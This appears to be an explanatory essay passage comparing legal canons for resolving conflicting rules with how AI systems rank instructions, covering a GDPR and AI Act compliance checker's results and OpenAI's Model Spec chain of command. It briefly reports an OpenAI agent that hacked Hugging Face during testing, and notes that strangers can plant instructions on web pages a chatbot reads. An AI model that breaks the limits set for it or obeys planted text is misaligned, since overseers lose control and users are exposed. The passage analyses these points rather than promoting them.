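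Only six of the 46 studies in the review could handle changes in the law. Most of the six did this by writing a new specification and rechecking the procedure against it. The review found that methods for designing compliant procedures in advance didn't address cases already under way when the law changed. For example, a bank halfway through processing a loan application would need to know whether the old rules still apply to it.

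The canons may have been neglected partly because few of these programs contained enough law for them to matter. Only 21 of the 46 studies translated actual regulations, and none claimed to have formalised a whole law. A program that contains only a few paragraphs of one statute can't have a conflict between two statutes. The search ended in September 2017, so the figures don't cover Catala or other later work.

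### A checklist for a language model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLens*, use a language model to read the facts of a case and ordinary code to combine its answers. The system judges whether a described situation complies with the European Union's data protection regulation (the GDPR) or its AI Act. They cite all three canons as the way judges resolve conflicts, then adopt one order of precedence for provisions within a regulation:

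1. the scope of the regulation
2. special conditions, such as the rules on children or health data
3. common provisions, such as the rules on when processing data is lawful
4. general principles

For the GDPR, the language model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about individual provisions. The code works out a result for each group, and a result from a higher group overrides one from a lower group. For example, consent can normally make it lawful to process someone's data, but if a child under 13 agrees to a chatbot's terms of use, the special condition for children requires a guardian's authorisation.

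Li and colleagues' approach is mostly lex specialis. They leave out conflicts between regulations, and the provisions of a single regulation share the same rank and date, so neither can determine which provision prevails.

Putting general principles last is questionable. Suppose a shop has a customer's valid consent but collects far more data than it needs. Under the GDPR, the shop must have a lawful basis, such as consent, and also follow the principle of collecting no more than necessary. It can do both, so the two requirements don't conflict. If the system lets consent override the breach of principle, it approves unlawful data collection.

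Li and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases, with and without their method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | AI Act, without | AI Act, with | GDPR, without | GDPR, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.67 | 86.60 | 86.88 | 88.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.16 | 88.11 | 92.19 | 91.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.00 | 86.31 | 90.44 | 80.89 |
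| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.00 | 89.16 | 92.03 | 83.12 |
| GPT-5 | 74.83 | 86.33 | 87.57 | 81.85 |

With the method, all eight models did better on the AI Act, and seven did worse on the GDPR. Since 478 of the GDPR cases were violations, a program that always answered "prohibited" would score 76 percent, not far below DeepSeek-R1's score with the method.

The improvement on the AI Act is weak evidence that the order of precedence helps. For that law, Li and colleagues turned an online questionnaire, the EU AI Act Compliance Checker, into code that works out a result from the answers. They think its questions match their four levels, but the improvement may come from asking good questions in a sensible sequence. Higher groups can overrule lower ones most directly in the GDPR half of the code, where accuracy usually fell. Rerunning the GDPR questions without the ordering would show whether the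 ordering caused the fall.

Missing facts are another possible cause. GPT-4o-mini found at least one unknown factor in 99 percent of the GDPR cases, and about five per case on average. A system can't tell whether the rule for children displaces the general rule on consent if it doesn't know the customer's age. In one case, Microsoft had told users about changes to its privacy policy, and the answer key counted this as permitted. Gemini found no evidence of consent and wasn't sure whether a contract justified the processing, so the code returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues think Gemini's answer may have been right.

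### Whose instructions should a chatbot follow?

A chatbot receives instructions from the company that trained it, from developers who build products on it and from the people who use those products. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* sets out how its models should treat these instructions. The edition of 27 October 2025 describes a "chain of command" that governs "how the model should prioritize and reconcile multiple instructions". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain includes the Model Spec itself as well as instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

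*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, summarises the order of precedence as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Platform rules came from OpenAI, and untrusted text included material such as web pages that the model read during a task. Within a level, explicit instructions prevailed over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones.

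Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's own products, and a customer asks it to compare a kettle with a rival's. The customer's request is later and more specific, but the shop's instruction prevails because developers rank above users. This is lex superior, justified by something like delegation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within the bounds set by both.

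The edition of 29 October 2026 updated the chain of command, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a line-by-line comparison with the previous edition, finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Principles differ in what it takes to override them:

- **Root-level** instructions come only from the Model Spec and sit at the top of the hierarchy.
- **User-level** principles hold unless the user explicitly overrides them.
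- **Guidelines** are weak defaults, which can give way to what a user merely implies.

OpenAI wrote all three, so a rule's rank here doesn't depend only on its author's rank. Similarly, in contract law, legislatures write default terms that the parties may replace. The new edition also moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. thezvi regrets the move, but mentions an AI model's assessment that users could already do what the change allows.

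Specificity doesn't appear in the 2025 summary of the order. Explicitness is different, because an explicit instruction can be very broad. Suppose a user says, "When I ask about my medication, give me every detail," and a week later in the same conversation, "Keep all your answers short." Both instructions are explicit and come from the same person, so under the 2025 order the later one prevails and she gets a short answer about her medication. Under lex specialis, she would get every detail because the medication instruction is more specific.

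The October 2026 edition discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. According to thezvi, the model should consider other evidence of what the person wants, cover both readings if it can, and ask if necessary. It could therefore give a brief answer and offer the details. Judges who presume a rational legislator also try to work out what someone wanted, but they can rarely ask. A chatbot can take a few seconds to ask whoever wrote the rule, unless it is working alone on a long task.

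The same edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says the values were already in the document and that the new structure explains why the model should behave as it does. The values therefore serve mainly as a guide to interpreting the specific rules. thezvi points out that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

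Anthropic, another AI company, has written what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes Anthropic's approach as using written principles to guide the model's behaviour and make its values more transparent. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Character may help more when two instructions have equal rank and no rule settles the conflict. Outsiders can check a ranked list more easily because they can see which instruction should have prevailed.

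OpenAI relies most on rank, Olson and colleagues on date, and Li and colleagues on specificity. The difference makes sense given who writes the rules. A single speaker can change her mind, and a single regulation can contain exceptions, so date and specificity are good evidence of what the author meant. A chatbot also reads text from strangers, who can put the newest and most specific instruction it has read on a web page but can't give that instruction a developer's rank.

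### From the stated order to behaviour

Writing down an order of precedence doesn't ensure that a model follows it. CNA reports that OpenAI has admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition, and that it is exploring new training methods. Timing explains some of the gap. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another edition on 18 August, only ten weeks earlier, and a model can't have learned a text that didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. Each new edition therefore replaces the old one on paper before models are trained to follow it.

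OpenAI's admission covers the whole document, so we can't learn from it how often a model lets a user override a developer. CNA also mentions the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. This is serious evidence that models can break the limits set for them, but the agent was pursuing a goal, and it doesn't show how models choose between conflicting instructions.

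Ordinary conversations are poor evidence of which rule a chatbot follows, because rank, date and specificity usually vary together. The developer's instruction typically comes first and is broad, while the user's comes later and is narrow. If a shop's chatbot compares kettles for a user after the shop told it not to, it may have followed the latest instruction, the most specific one or the one from the person it was talking to.

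Changing one factor at a time, as in the benchmark suggested earlier for legal norms, could separate these explanations. Under OpenAI's order, the developer's instruction should prevail whether or not it is narrower or later. A second set of conflicts, between two instructions from the same user, would test the rule that the later one prevails. The most useful pairs would be those like the medication example, where the earlier instruction is more specific, because the result under the stated order may differ from what most people think the user wants.
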